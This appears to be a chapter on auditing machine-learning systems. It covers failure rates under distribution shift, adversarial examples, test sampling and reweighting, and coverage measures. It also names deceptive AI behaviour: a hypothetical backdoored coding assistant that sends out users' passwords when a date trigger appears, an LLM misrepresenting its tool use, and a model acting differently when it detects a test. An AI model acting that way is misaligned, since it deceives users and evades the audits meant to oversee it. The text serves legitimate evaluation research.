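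*CNS-Bench* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. This benchmark increases a shift gradually, for example by making photographs look more and more like cartoons. The ranking of the classifiers changed with both the kind and the strength of the shift. The network ConvNeXt was more accurate than DeiT3 on ordinary images but less robust to the shifts. Larger models performed better under the shifts, though partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

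Failure rates can even fall under a shift. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested object detectors, including some built on models that process both images and text, against printed patches designed to confuse them. It then repeated the test on Waymo driving scenes that nobody had used in designing the patches. The patches' success rate against one model, InternVL3-2B, fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, perhaps partly because the patches were badly matched to the new scenes. The kind of failure changed more than the rate did. On the original scenes, nearly all failures were omissions, in which the model reported no object at all. Omissions fell from 56.7% of cases on those scenes to 4.6% on the Waymo scenes. In most of the remaining Waymo failures, the model put the object in the wrong place or reported the wrong object, mistakes that the software receiving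 its output cannot detect. Three conventional detectors in the same study continued to fail mainly by omission.

Measuring a shift in the data is also easier than predicting its effect on performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared 20 batches of data from each of two outside sites with data from the site where a tumour classifier was in use. All 40 batches had much higher shift scores than the data from that site. The paper recommends using such scores as an early warning that performance may have changed, which is a more modest use than estimating how far it has fallen.

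Li and colleagues point out that a score computed from a system's own internal features measures whether those features are atypical, and the features may not capture what makes the input unusual. If the obstacle detector has learned to rely mainly on contrast, a dark horse at dusk may produce almost the same features as an empty road. The score would then be low on a frame where the detector fails.

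### Most failures fall on ordinary inputs

Even when a system fails more often on rare inputs, those inputs may account for very few of its failures. Suppose a class contains 1 input in 10,000, and the system fails on 2% of that class and on 0.1% of everything else. Among a million inputs, 100 are rare, and the system fails on about 2 of them. It also fails on about 1,000 of the other 999,900. The rare class therefore has a failure rate 20 times higher but accounts for only about 0.2% of the failures.

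If the system failed on every rare input, those failures would still make up only about 9% of all failures. An engineer who wanted to reduce total failures would do better to work on the ordinary inputs, unless the rare failures were much more harmful.

The auditor can also calculate the chance that a failed input was rare. An input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rare before she knows whether it failed, and about a 1 in 500 chance once she learns that it did. By the law of likelihood, the failure favours the hypothesis that the input was rare by a factor of 20, but the input was still probably an ordinary one.

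The share of failures that occur on the rare class changes with the input distribution. If the rare class is snow and the vehicle moves to a place where 10% of frames contain snow, a million frames contain about 2,000 failures on snow and 900 on everything else, so snow accounts for 69% of the failures.

### Failures close to ordinary inputs

Someone who searches can often find a change to an image that is too small for a person to see but makes a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered images *adversarial examples*. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation among the driving tasks they threaten. A failure this close to an ordinary input need not be evidence of hidden behaviour, however bizarre it looks, because in a space with many dimensions even a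 very small error rate can put failures that close.

To see why, take one frame that the obstacle detector classifies correctly and add random noise to it. Each of the 150,528 brightness values receives an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Assume that the failure region has a flat edge, so that it consists of everything beyond some plane at distance d from the original frame. Only the part of the noise that points straight towards the plane matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The probability that a noisy copy fails is therefore

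p = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 10⁻⁶, the distance is 4.75σ. The noise typically has a length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ, so the nearest failure is about 80 times closer to the original frame than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise almost never causes a failure because its length is spread over all 150,528 directions, and it rarely goes far enough in the direction of the nearest failure.

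These distances correspond to tiny changes in pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the edge is 0.475 away. If the direction to the edge depends equally on all the brightness values, changing about a third of them by one level out of 256 is enough to reach it, and nobody would see the difference.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the flat-edge formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* and check whether it describes real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then searched for the nearest failure with an algorithm that follows the network's gradients, the directions in which its error grows fastest. For most images from both the CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collections, the distance to this failure was close to the formula's prediction. The formula is only an approximation,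 however. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted an error of one particular kind at a distance of 0.246 and the search found one at 0.189, but a search for any kind of error found one at 0.024.

By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noisy copies of an image fail with probability p below one half, then at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure, whatever the shape of the failure region. For a given p, failures are furthest away when the region has a flat edge. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the original image could be further from any failure.

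Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier studied an artificial task in which they could work out the correct answer for every input. A network had to decide which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a random point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but the researchers found errors by searching. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also proved a bound for spheres, similar to the isoperimetric one, which shows that any network that misclassifies a given small share of the inner sphere must have errors close to most points on that sphere.

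"Adversarial Spheres" studied a network simple enough to understand completely. Its decision depended on 500 coefficients, and it made no errors if and only if all of them lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of its coefficients were outside that range. It still made no errors on 20 million random points, because the coefficients that were too high and those that were too low cancelled out on nearly every input. It failed on the few inputs where they did not cancel, but it applied the same formula to those inputs as to all others, so these were ordinary errors rather than deviant behaviour. When the same kind of network was trained on 50 million points, all its coefficients fell within the range.

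### Other explanations for nearby failures

Geometry does not fully explain why real networks have failures so close to ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues tested their geometric explanation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical failure region that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An actual network that failed on 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a network whose failures were about five times as far away. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not fully explain the adversarial examples seen in practice.

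A second explanation is that networks learn patterns that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, changed each training image slightly so that a network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. An image that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified unaltered images with good accuracy, so the small changes must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, even though people cannot see them. On this view, the original network was applying its usual rule when it made its mistakes, and the small changes had altered the evidence that the rule relied on.

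Ilyas and colleagues allowed that other causes might exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found two kinds of adversarial example. They trained copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an image that fooled one copy also changed the answers of the others. If it did, the copies had probably learned the same fragile pattern from the data; otherwise, the failure was a blind spot in one copy's weights. When they slightly rotated, cropped and recoloured the images, 95% of those from a standard attack still received the wrong label the attacker had chosen, while 86% of those designed to fool only one copy went back to the correct label. Blind spots were common when the attack could make only tiny changes and almost disappeared when it could make larger ones. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds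 probably lie on a continuum.

An auditor can use the same tests on a failure she has found. If slight cropping makes it disappear, or retrained copies of the system do not share it, she has probably found an isolated blind spot. A failure that persists in both tests more likely comes from something the system learned from its data, though neither result suggests a hidden aim.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a third explanation, that networks accept far too many inputs as members of each class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Natural photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20 directions. The images accepted by a standard network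 varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available, and looked like static to people. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly all the available directions, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those that accepted a less varied set of images were also harder to fool, as this explanation predicts, but the correlation does not prove that the excess variety causes the failures.

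Their results also weaken the argument from strange inputs. A network that confidently labels static as "cat" fails on a vast number of inputs, nearly all of which have a negligible chance of occurring in use. We would therefore expect to be able to find another such input under any hypothesis about the network. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to be similar, with probably enormous numbers of gibberish prompts that lead to any given next word. An alarming answer to gibberish is therefore weak evidence that the model has an aim of its own.

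### Marks of deviant behaviour

The law of likelihood can also help the auditor decide whether a failure is deviant, if she compares definite hypotheses. The first might be that the detector makes ordinary errors on 2% of the frames in each of 10,000 rare classes, and the second that it also switches to a different rule on one of those classes, though she has no idea which. A failure on one horse frame has a probability of 2% on the first hypothesis and about 2.01% on the second, so it hardly favours either. If she had a prior reason to suspect horses in particular, the second probability would be close to 100%, and the same failure would favour deviance by a factor of 50.

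She can learn much more by testing further frames of the same kind. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 2%, the probability that the detector fails on all 20 of 20 new horse frames is about 10⁻³⁴. If the detector fails on one special class, and she doesn't know which, the probability is about 1 in 10,000. Twenty failures would therefore clearly have a common cause. But the detector would also fail on all 20 frames if it saw no horses in training and never learned to recognise them. Both deviant behaviour and a gap in training can produce failures that share a condition and recur when someone reproduces it.

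An auditor can distinguish ignorance from a switch to a different rule by changing one feature of the input at a time. A detector that has never learned about horses will probably also miss cows and ponies, and it may do better when the animal stands out clearly against the road. A switch to a different rule could produce a much sharper boundary between the inputs the detector misses and those it catches. For example, a detector might miss ambulances at every distance and in every light, but never miss a white van of the same size with similar markings. Ignorance does not explain this pattern, because the detector must be able to recognise ambulances to miss them so selectively.

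Coherence and competence are the most informative signs of deviant behaviour, because an ordinary error usually damages the output, while a system that follows a different rule can carry it out skilfully. For example, a coding assistant might start to write broken programs when the documents it reads contain dates after 2032. The unfamiliar dates may have confused it. If it instead writes programs that run correctly but also send the user's passwords to an outside address, confusion is a poor explanation, because working code of that kind is seldom written by accident. The case for deviance is stronger still if the behaviour stops when an auditor changes only the dates to earlier ones, and returns when she restores the originals.

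Competence is harder to judge in the obstacle detector than in a language model, because the detector outputs only "obstacle" or "clear". One wrong "clear" looks like any other, so the auditor has to rely on the pattern across many frames. A language model's answer can contain hundreds of words, so a single answer may be enough to show that the model was pursuing something systematically.

Deviant behaviour need not have all these marks. A system could follow a different rule clumsily, or change its behaviour under a condition that no person would recognise, especially if someone had planted the trigger deliberately. The marks are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for ruling one out. To check for them, the auditor must also find at least one failure and reproduce the condition that caused it, and her success at both depends on which inputs she tests.

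## Choosing the distribution from which tests are drawn

A failure probability depends on the input distribution, so testers can correctly measure different failure rates for the same system if they draw inputs from different distributions. Suppose the obstacle detector fails on 1% of frames that show a person in the lane and on 1 in 100,000 of all other frames. In use, 0.1% of frames show a person in the lane, so the detector fails on about 2 frames in 100,000. If its engineers had added frames to the training data until 5% showed a person in the lane, and then tested the detector on frames held back from that data, they would measure about 51 failures in 100,000. On a test set where half the frames show a person in the lane, they would measure about 500.

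An auditor therefore has to decide what she wants to know before she decides where to get her test inputs.

### Candidate distributions

The table lists six common sources of test inputs.

| Source of test inputs | Question it answers | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training distribution | How well did the system learn what its developers trained it on? | Differences between the training data and use |
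| Logged use | How often would the system have failed on past inputs? | Inputs too rare to be in the log, and changes since |
| Operational profile | How often will it fail if use follows the stated frequencies? | Kinds of input that nobody listed, and wrong frequencies |
| A simulator's scenarios | How often does it fail in simulated situations of the chosen kinds? | Differences between the simulator and the world |
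| A set enriched with hard cases | How well does it handle known difficulties? | How often those difficulties arise, and unknown ones |
| A distribution optimised to find failures | Can the system fail, and on what? | How often it fails in use |

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes testing from such a profile as an established practice for conventional software, supported by industry standards. A profile covers only the kinds of input that someone listed, so it lacks the unanticipated details found in a log of real inputs. However, it can include kinds of input that have not occurred yet, such as the first snowfall after a vehicle goes into service.

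*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) distinguishes operational testing, which estimates how likely a program is to fail in use, from debug testing, which looks for inputs that make it fail. It also notes that testers of neural networks usually have no operational profile (the distribution of inputs in use), only unlabelled inputs from operation. Someone has to work out the correct answer for each input before it can serve as a test.

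Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use a profile to estimate a classifier's probability of failure. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each cell, and average these error rates, weighting each cell by its probability under the profile. They demonstrated the method on simplified cases. Camera images would require far too many cells, so testers have to use a few broad classes instead.

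*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) argues that debug testing can waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or that users will hardly ever encounter. It proposes searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of failures, but a tester who follows the advice strictly could neglect a rare class of inputs whose failures are very severe.

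### Reweighting from tests to use

The auditor can test on one distribution and draw conclusions about another. Let f be the density of the use distribution D and t the density of the test distribution T. The failure probability in use is

p = ∫ f(x) dx = ∫ [f(x)/t(x)] t(x) dx,

where both integrals run over the failure region F. The second integral is an average over test inputs in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = f(x)/t(x). After n tests, the estimate of p is therefore the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by n. Like any density ratio, the weight does not depend on the coordinates.

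The identity requires t(x) to be positive wherever f(x) is positive, so the test distribution has to cover every input that can occur in use. Covering only the failures would be enough, but the auditor does not know in advance where they are. If no tests take place at night, the estimate leaves out failures at night, and no weighting of the daytime tests can correct for this.

Suppose the auditor tests the detector on 20,000 frames, half of which show a person. A frame with a person has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other frame has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. She can expect about 100 failures on the frames with people, which add 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. The true value is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the other half of it comes from ordinary frames. Her estimate is right on average, but about 90% of the time the 10,000 ordinary frames contain no failure, and the estimate is then about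 half the true value. If they contain one failure, its large weight raises the estimate to about 11 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the true value.

One safeguard is to draw some of the tests from the use distribution itself. DNV recommends a mixture in which a share α of the tests comes from a distribution that targets failures and the rest from ordinary operation. The test density is then at least (1 − α) f(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when 90% of the tests target failures. The mixture also covers every input that the assumed use distribution includes.

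Nobody can calculate f(x)/t(x) for an individual photograph, so the example above gives every frame in a class the same weight. This assumes that the test frames in each class are representative of the frames of that class encountered in use. If the testers photographed people only standing upright in daylight, the estimate does not apply to people lying down at dusk. The weights are easier to calculate in a simulator, because the testers choose how often each speed, distance and weather condition occurs. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) weights each simulated scenario by its assumed frequency on the road divided by the frequency with which the testers sample it. Using such weights to estimate very small probabilities is known as importance sampling.

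### Dividing tests between ordinary and rare inputs

The auditor can also set the number of tests for each class directly. Statisticians call the classes strata and this method stratified sampling. Suppose a failure on an ordinary frame is usually a needless stop and causes 1 unit of harm, while a failure on a frame with a person in the lane causes 1,000.

| | Ordinary inputs | Rare inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
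| Share of use | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| Cost per failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Contribution to expected loss | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Share of use × standard deviation of loss | 0.0032 | 0.0995 |
| Share of tests | 3% | 97% |

The two classes produce about equally many failures, but the rare inputs carry about 1,000 times as much expected loss.

To estimate the total expected loss as precisely as possible, the auditor should minimise the variance of her estimate. If class h makes up a share W of use, has failure rate p and cost c per failure, and receives n tests, it contributes W²c²p(1 − p)/n to the variance. At the best split, one extra test reduces the variance by the same amount in either class. This happens when n is proportional to

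W × c × √(p(1 − p)),

which is the class's share of use times the standard deviation of its loss. The rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and it gives the rare inputs 0.0995 / (0.0995 + 0.0032), or about 97% of the tests.

Neyman allocation estimates the loss far more precisely than random sampling from ordinary use. Out of 10,000 frames drawn at random from use, only about 10 would show a person, and the system would most likely fail on none of them. The standard error of the estimated loss would be about three times the loss. With Neyman allocation, 10,000 tests reduce the standard error to about a tenth of the loss. Random sampling would need over nine million tests to do as well.

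The result depends heavily on the severity weights. If the auditor wants to estimate the failure probability regardless of severity, she sets both weights to 1, and the same rule gives the rare inputs only 3% of the tests. The expense of testing also affects the split. If a test with a person in the lane costs 100 times as much to stage as an ordinary one, then under the original weights the best split for a fixed budget gives the rare inputs about 76% of the tests.

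Neyman allocation requires the failure rates, which are what the tests are supposed to measure. The usual solution is *pilot sampling*, in which the auditor runs a small first batch in each class, estimates the rates from it, and uses them to allocate the remaining tests. This can badly misallocate tests when failures are rare. A pilot of 200 tests in the rare class has about a 13% chance of containing no failures. An auditor who takes that result at face value would estimate the failure rate as zero and give the most important class no further tests.

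The auditor can avoid an estimate of zero by adding half a failure to each class's count and one test to its total. After 200 tests with no failures, the estimated rate is then 0.5/201, or about 0.25%. If the pilot finds two failures on rare frames and none on ordinary frames, the rare class gets about 69% of the remaining tests. This is less than the ideal 97% because 200 ordinary tests are too few to show that the ordinary rate is as low as 10⁻⁵. If the pilot finds no failures in either class, each class gets about half of the remaining tests. The auditor can repeat the calculation as results come in, and a minimum number of tests in every class protects against misleading early results.

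*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a rule that can be applied without knowing failure rates. It allocates extra tests in proportion to the square root of each scenario's frequency, so a scenario that is 10,000 times rarer than another gets only 100 times fewer extra tests. For the two classes in the example, the rule would give the rare inputs about 3% of the extra tests. This is 30 times their share of use but far below the 97% that their failure rate and cost justify.

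### Operating conditions of automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles design their tests around the *operational design domain*, or ODD, the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. California's legal definition, which Waymo (2026) quotes in a statement to the state's regulator, includes geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter that limits the search for test scenarios to those relevant to the system's intended use.

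In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN News reported. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It does this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by simulation, track tests and road tests across the operational design domain (ODD). The rules do not prescribe fixed performance figures, so the safety case depends heavily on which scenarios the manufacturer chooses and how often it assumes they occur.

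An ODD specifies which conditions are allowed, but not how often they occur. Two fleets could have the same ODD even if one drives mostly on empty suburban roads and the other mostly past schools at the end of the school day. Testers also need these frequencies to calculate risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes them from many kilometres of recorded driving. For each scenario, it multiplies the probability of a crash by the severity of the crash and the frequency of the scenario, then integrates the product over all scenarios in the ODD. The result is the expected loss from the earlier example, with many scenarios instead of two classes, and it estimates the risk that remains when the vehicle goes on the road.

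The calculation leaves out scenarios that nobody has recorded or imagined. Regulators know about this problem. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a French government document, says that European and UN rules aim to cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations, and it stresses the importance of feedback from vehicles in service.

It also leaves out what happens beyond the ODD. Waymo says its vehicles are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if they encounter conditions outside their operating limits. But a vehicle has to detect fog before it can respond to it. Suppose 0.1% of frames come from outside the ODD, and the system fails on 1% of those and on one in a million of the rest. About 91% of its failures then happen outside the ODD, and tests confined to the ODD would miss all of these. A drafting proposal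 for the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, addresses this by allowing assessors to run confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

### Real conversations with language models

Developers of language models can test a new model on what users wrote to the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of bad answers is a forecast of how often users will see them after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between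 August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of misbehaviour rates from simulated deployment were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, compared with 7 for a test set enriched with hard cases. A test set built to provoke failures can be expected to predict these changes less well, because a model can improve on the hardest prompts while getting worse on ordinary ones.

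However, the simulation was not clearly more accurate for GPT-5.4 than the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although the researchers had predicted that it would be. Many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

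Another advantage of real conversations is that the model can't easily detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. If every test input carries some sign that it is a test, the test distribution gives zero probability to inputs without the sign. A model that behaves differently without the sign could then pass every test, however the auditor weights the results.

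The method misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and says adversarial tests remain necessary for rarer failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correct for the oversampling, which would apply the reweighting identity. The main study also excluded business customers, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts apply to only part of the model's use.

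### Drift and uncertainty about use

All of these calculations depend on a use distribution that the auditor knows only roughly and that changes over time. Someone has to measure this distribution, because examining the system more closely does not solve the problem. As a researcher at the Alignment Research Center points out, nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice.

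Evaluators can measure afterwards how much a change in users' messages matters. Williams and colleagues isolated its effect by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from both its own period of use and GPT-5.2's. The change accounted for fairly little of the error. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. However, the two sets of conversations were only one release apart, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold when a model gains new abilities that people use in new ways.

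Older data give some idea of what happens over a longer period. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that outside auditors can use without access to a company's private logs. According to OpenAI, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks than for the others. People rarely used chatbots for such tasks when WildChat was collected.

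Stratified results are more useful than a single overall failure rate when the input distribution drifts, because the auditor can recalculate the total using the new share of each class. If the delivery vehicle moves to a city centre where people appear in 0.3% of frames instead of 0.1%, she can calculate without new tests that the expected loss per frame rises from about 0.01 to 0.03. The recalculation is valid only if the failure rate within each class stays the same, which it may not if the people in the city centre are mostly crossing at night.

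When the auditor does not know how use will change, she can calculate the highest failure probability under any distribution within a stated distance of the assumed one. The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. One common choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If she allows a distance of 0.01, then in the worst case 1% of all probability moves from inputs that the detector handles correctly to inputs on which it fails. This raises the failure probability about 500-fold, from 0.00002 to just over 0.01. The bound is valid but of little use, because the allowed distance is so much larger than the original failure probability.

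She gets a more useful answer if she assumes that only the shares of the two classes can change, again by at most one percentage point. In the worst case, people then appear in 1.1% of frames, and the failure probability rises to about 0.00012, six times the original figure. If she instead assumes that no input becomes more than ten times as likely, the failure probability can rise at most tenfold. She needs evidence for either assumption. She can check past logs to see how much the class shares have varied from month to month, but past variation doesn't limit an opponent who chooses the inputs deliberately.

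A limit on how many times more likely an input can become also excludes inputs that were impossible before, because any multiple of zero is zero. When a developer gives a language model a new tool, or a city allows a new kind of vehicle on its roads, testers have to create new inputs, because they can't learn how the system will respond by reweighting old results.

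## What it means to cover a continuous input space

Testers of ordinary software often report what share of a program's code their tests have run. For the obstacle detector, the equivalent would be the share of possible images that its testers have tried. In a continuous input space this share is always zero, because each test is a single point and any finite number of points has zero volume. To get a coverage figure above zero, testers have to count each test as covering other inputs too, on the assumption that the system treats them like the tested one.

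### Distance between tests

In the geometric version, a test stands in for every input within some distance r of it. A set of tests covers the space at radius r if every input is within r of a test. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called dispersion, which is the smallest radius at which the tests cover the space. It equals the radius of the largest ball that contains no test.

Good spacing alone doesn't show how the system behaves between tests. For that, testers also need a limit on how fast its behaviour can change. Suppose a controller takes six sensor readings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and has a safety margin m(x) that is positive whenever it meets its specification. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a cap on how steeply the margin can change:

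|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

If L is 5, moving the input by 0.05 changes the margin by at most 0.25. So if every input lies within 0.05 of a test, and the margin is above 0.25 at every test, then the margin is above zero everywhere. A finite number of tests is then enough to prove that the controller never fails on any of the infinitely many inputs.

The difficulty is the number of tests. If distance means the largest difference in any one reading, testers can use ten values for each reading, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. That makes 10⁶ tests for six readings and 10²⁰ for 20, which would take over three million years at a million tests a second. With straight-line distance, the same kind of grid needs about 240 million tests for six readings and about 10³³ for 20. The obstacle detector has 150,528 inputs, so no grid is feasible.

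The argument also depends on knowing L, which can't be determined from tests. The steepest change between any two tests shows only that L is at least that large. A network's margin could dip sharply halfway between two tests and still be comfortable at every test. A reliable upper bound on L has to come from analyzing the network itself, which is already part of the work of a formal proof. That bound may be much higher than 5. If it is 50, the tests have to be ten times closer together, and six readings need 10¹² tests.

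Even with a known L, the margin must shrink wherever the correct answer changes. Suppose the detector must report "obstacle" for objects up to 40 metres away and "clear" beyond that. If its score varies continuously with distance, it must pass through zero somewhere near 40 metres. The margin there is below 0.25 no matter how many tests anyone runs, so the argument can establish correct behaviour only at some distance from the boundary.

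Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be too strict, since a single large gap determines it. One alternative takes a grid with spacing δ, finds the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, counts any distance above δ as δ, and averages:

coverage = 1 − (average distance / δ).

If 95 of 100 grid points have tests and the other five are at least δ from any test, coverage is 95%. But those five points could be next to each other in the only region where the system fails. Another alternative, star discrepancy, compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the volume and takes the largest difference. If half the tests fall in a region with a tenth of the volume, the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

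These measures depend on the choice of coordinates, as density does. Ten cubic parcels with edges of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 centimetres are evenly spaced by edge length, but only two of them are in the upper half of the range by volume.

A system may also never reach most of the space. In a simulator, for example, many states cannot arise from any sequence of events, so coverage stays low however long testing continues. As a remedy, Corso and colleagues describe tracking how much coverage each new test adds and stopping when the gain becomes small. A small gain can mean that the tests have reached nearly everything reachable, but it can also mean that the search keeps returning to the same places.

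### Named conditions and their combinations

Testers who cannot fill the space with points can divide it into cells and put at least one test in each. They usually define the cells by conditions such as light, road surface and type of object. Ten conditions with four values each produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, cells. *Combinatorial coverage* requires fewer tests. Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values from different conditions to occur together in some test, and three-way coverage requires the same of every triple. The ten conditions have only 720 such pairs, and each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all.

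The saving assumes that failures depend on only a few conditions at once. The four tests in this table include every pair of values for three conditions.

| Light | Road surface | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | Dry | Person |
| Day | Wet | Pallet |
| Dusk | Dry | Pallet |
| Dusk | Wet | Person |

The detector described earlier missed a grey pallet on wet asphalt at dusk. It could pass all four tests, because none of them combines dusk, a wet road and a pallet. Three-way coverage would include that combination, but it would take eight tests here and could still miss a failure that needed a fourth condition.

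Covering every cell also does little to test variation inside a cell. The cell "dusk, wet road, pallet" includes pallets at 5 metres and at 40, pallets of different colours, and roads with and without reflections from street lamps. Suppose testers run one randomly chosen test in each of 1,000 cells, and the system fails on 30% of the inputs in one cell and on none elsewhere. They can report 100% coverage, but there is a 70% chance that they found no failures.

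Smaller cells make it more plausible that the system behaves the same way throughout each one. But each added condition multiplies the number of cells, and dividing the space finely enough again requires the 10²⁰ tests of the geometric approach.

Testers can also use a model to define the conditions. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe a method called IDC, which uses a generative model to summarise each input as a short list of learned features and then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the learned features may not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, so an untested combination is harder to interpret than "dusk, wet road, pallet".

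### Neuron coverage

Another approach is to measure coverage inside the system instead of over its inputs. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, because almost any image makes the program run the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons (the network's basic computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

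Neuron coverage is based on the assumption that tests that activate more neurons exercise more of what the network can do. But a neuron that has been active once may behave differently in combination with other neurons, and many failures come from such combinations. Checking that each neuron had been active would not have revealed the failures in the sphere task described earlier, which occurred when errors in the network's coefficients did not cancel out.

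Neuron coverage can also be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and reports that testers could still find unusual failures after that point. The figure depends heavily on the threshold too. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured it on language models, where the same test texts produced very different results:

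| Threshold | LLaMA-2 | BERT | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

An auditor who reads that a test set achieved 97% neuron coverage therefore learns very little without the threshold, and not much with it.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find faults. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car from camera images. They then calculated how a test set's neuron coverage correlated with how many of its images fooled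 the network, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the possible answers.

| Property | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults found | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Evenly spread outputs | 3 | 21 |

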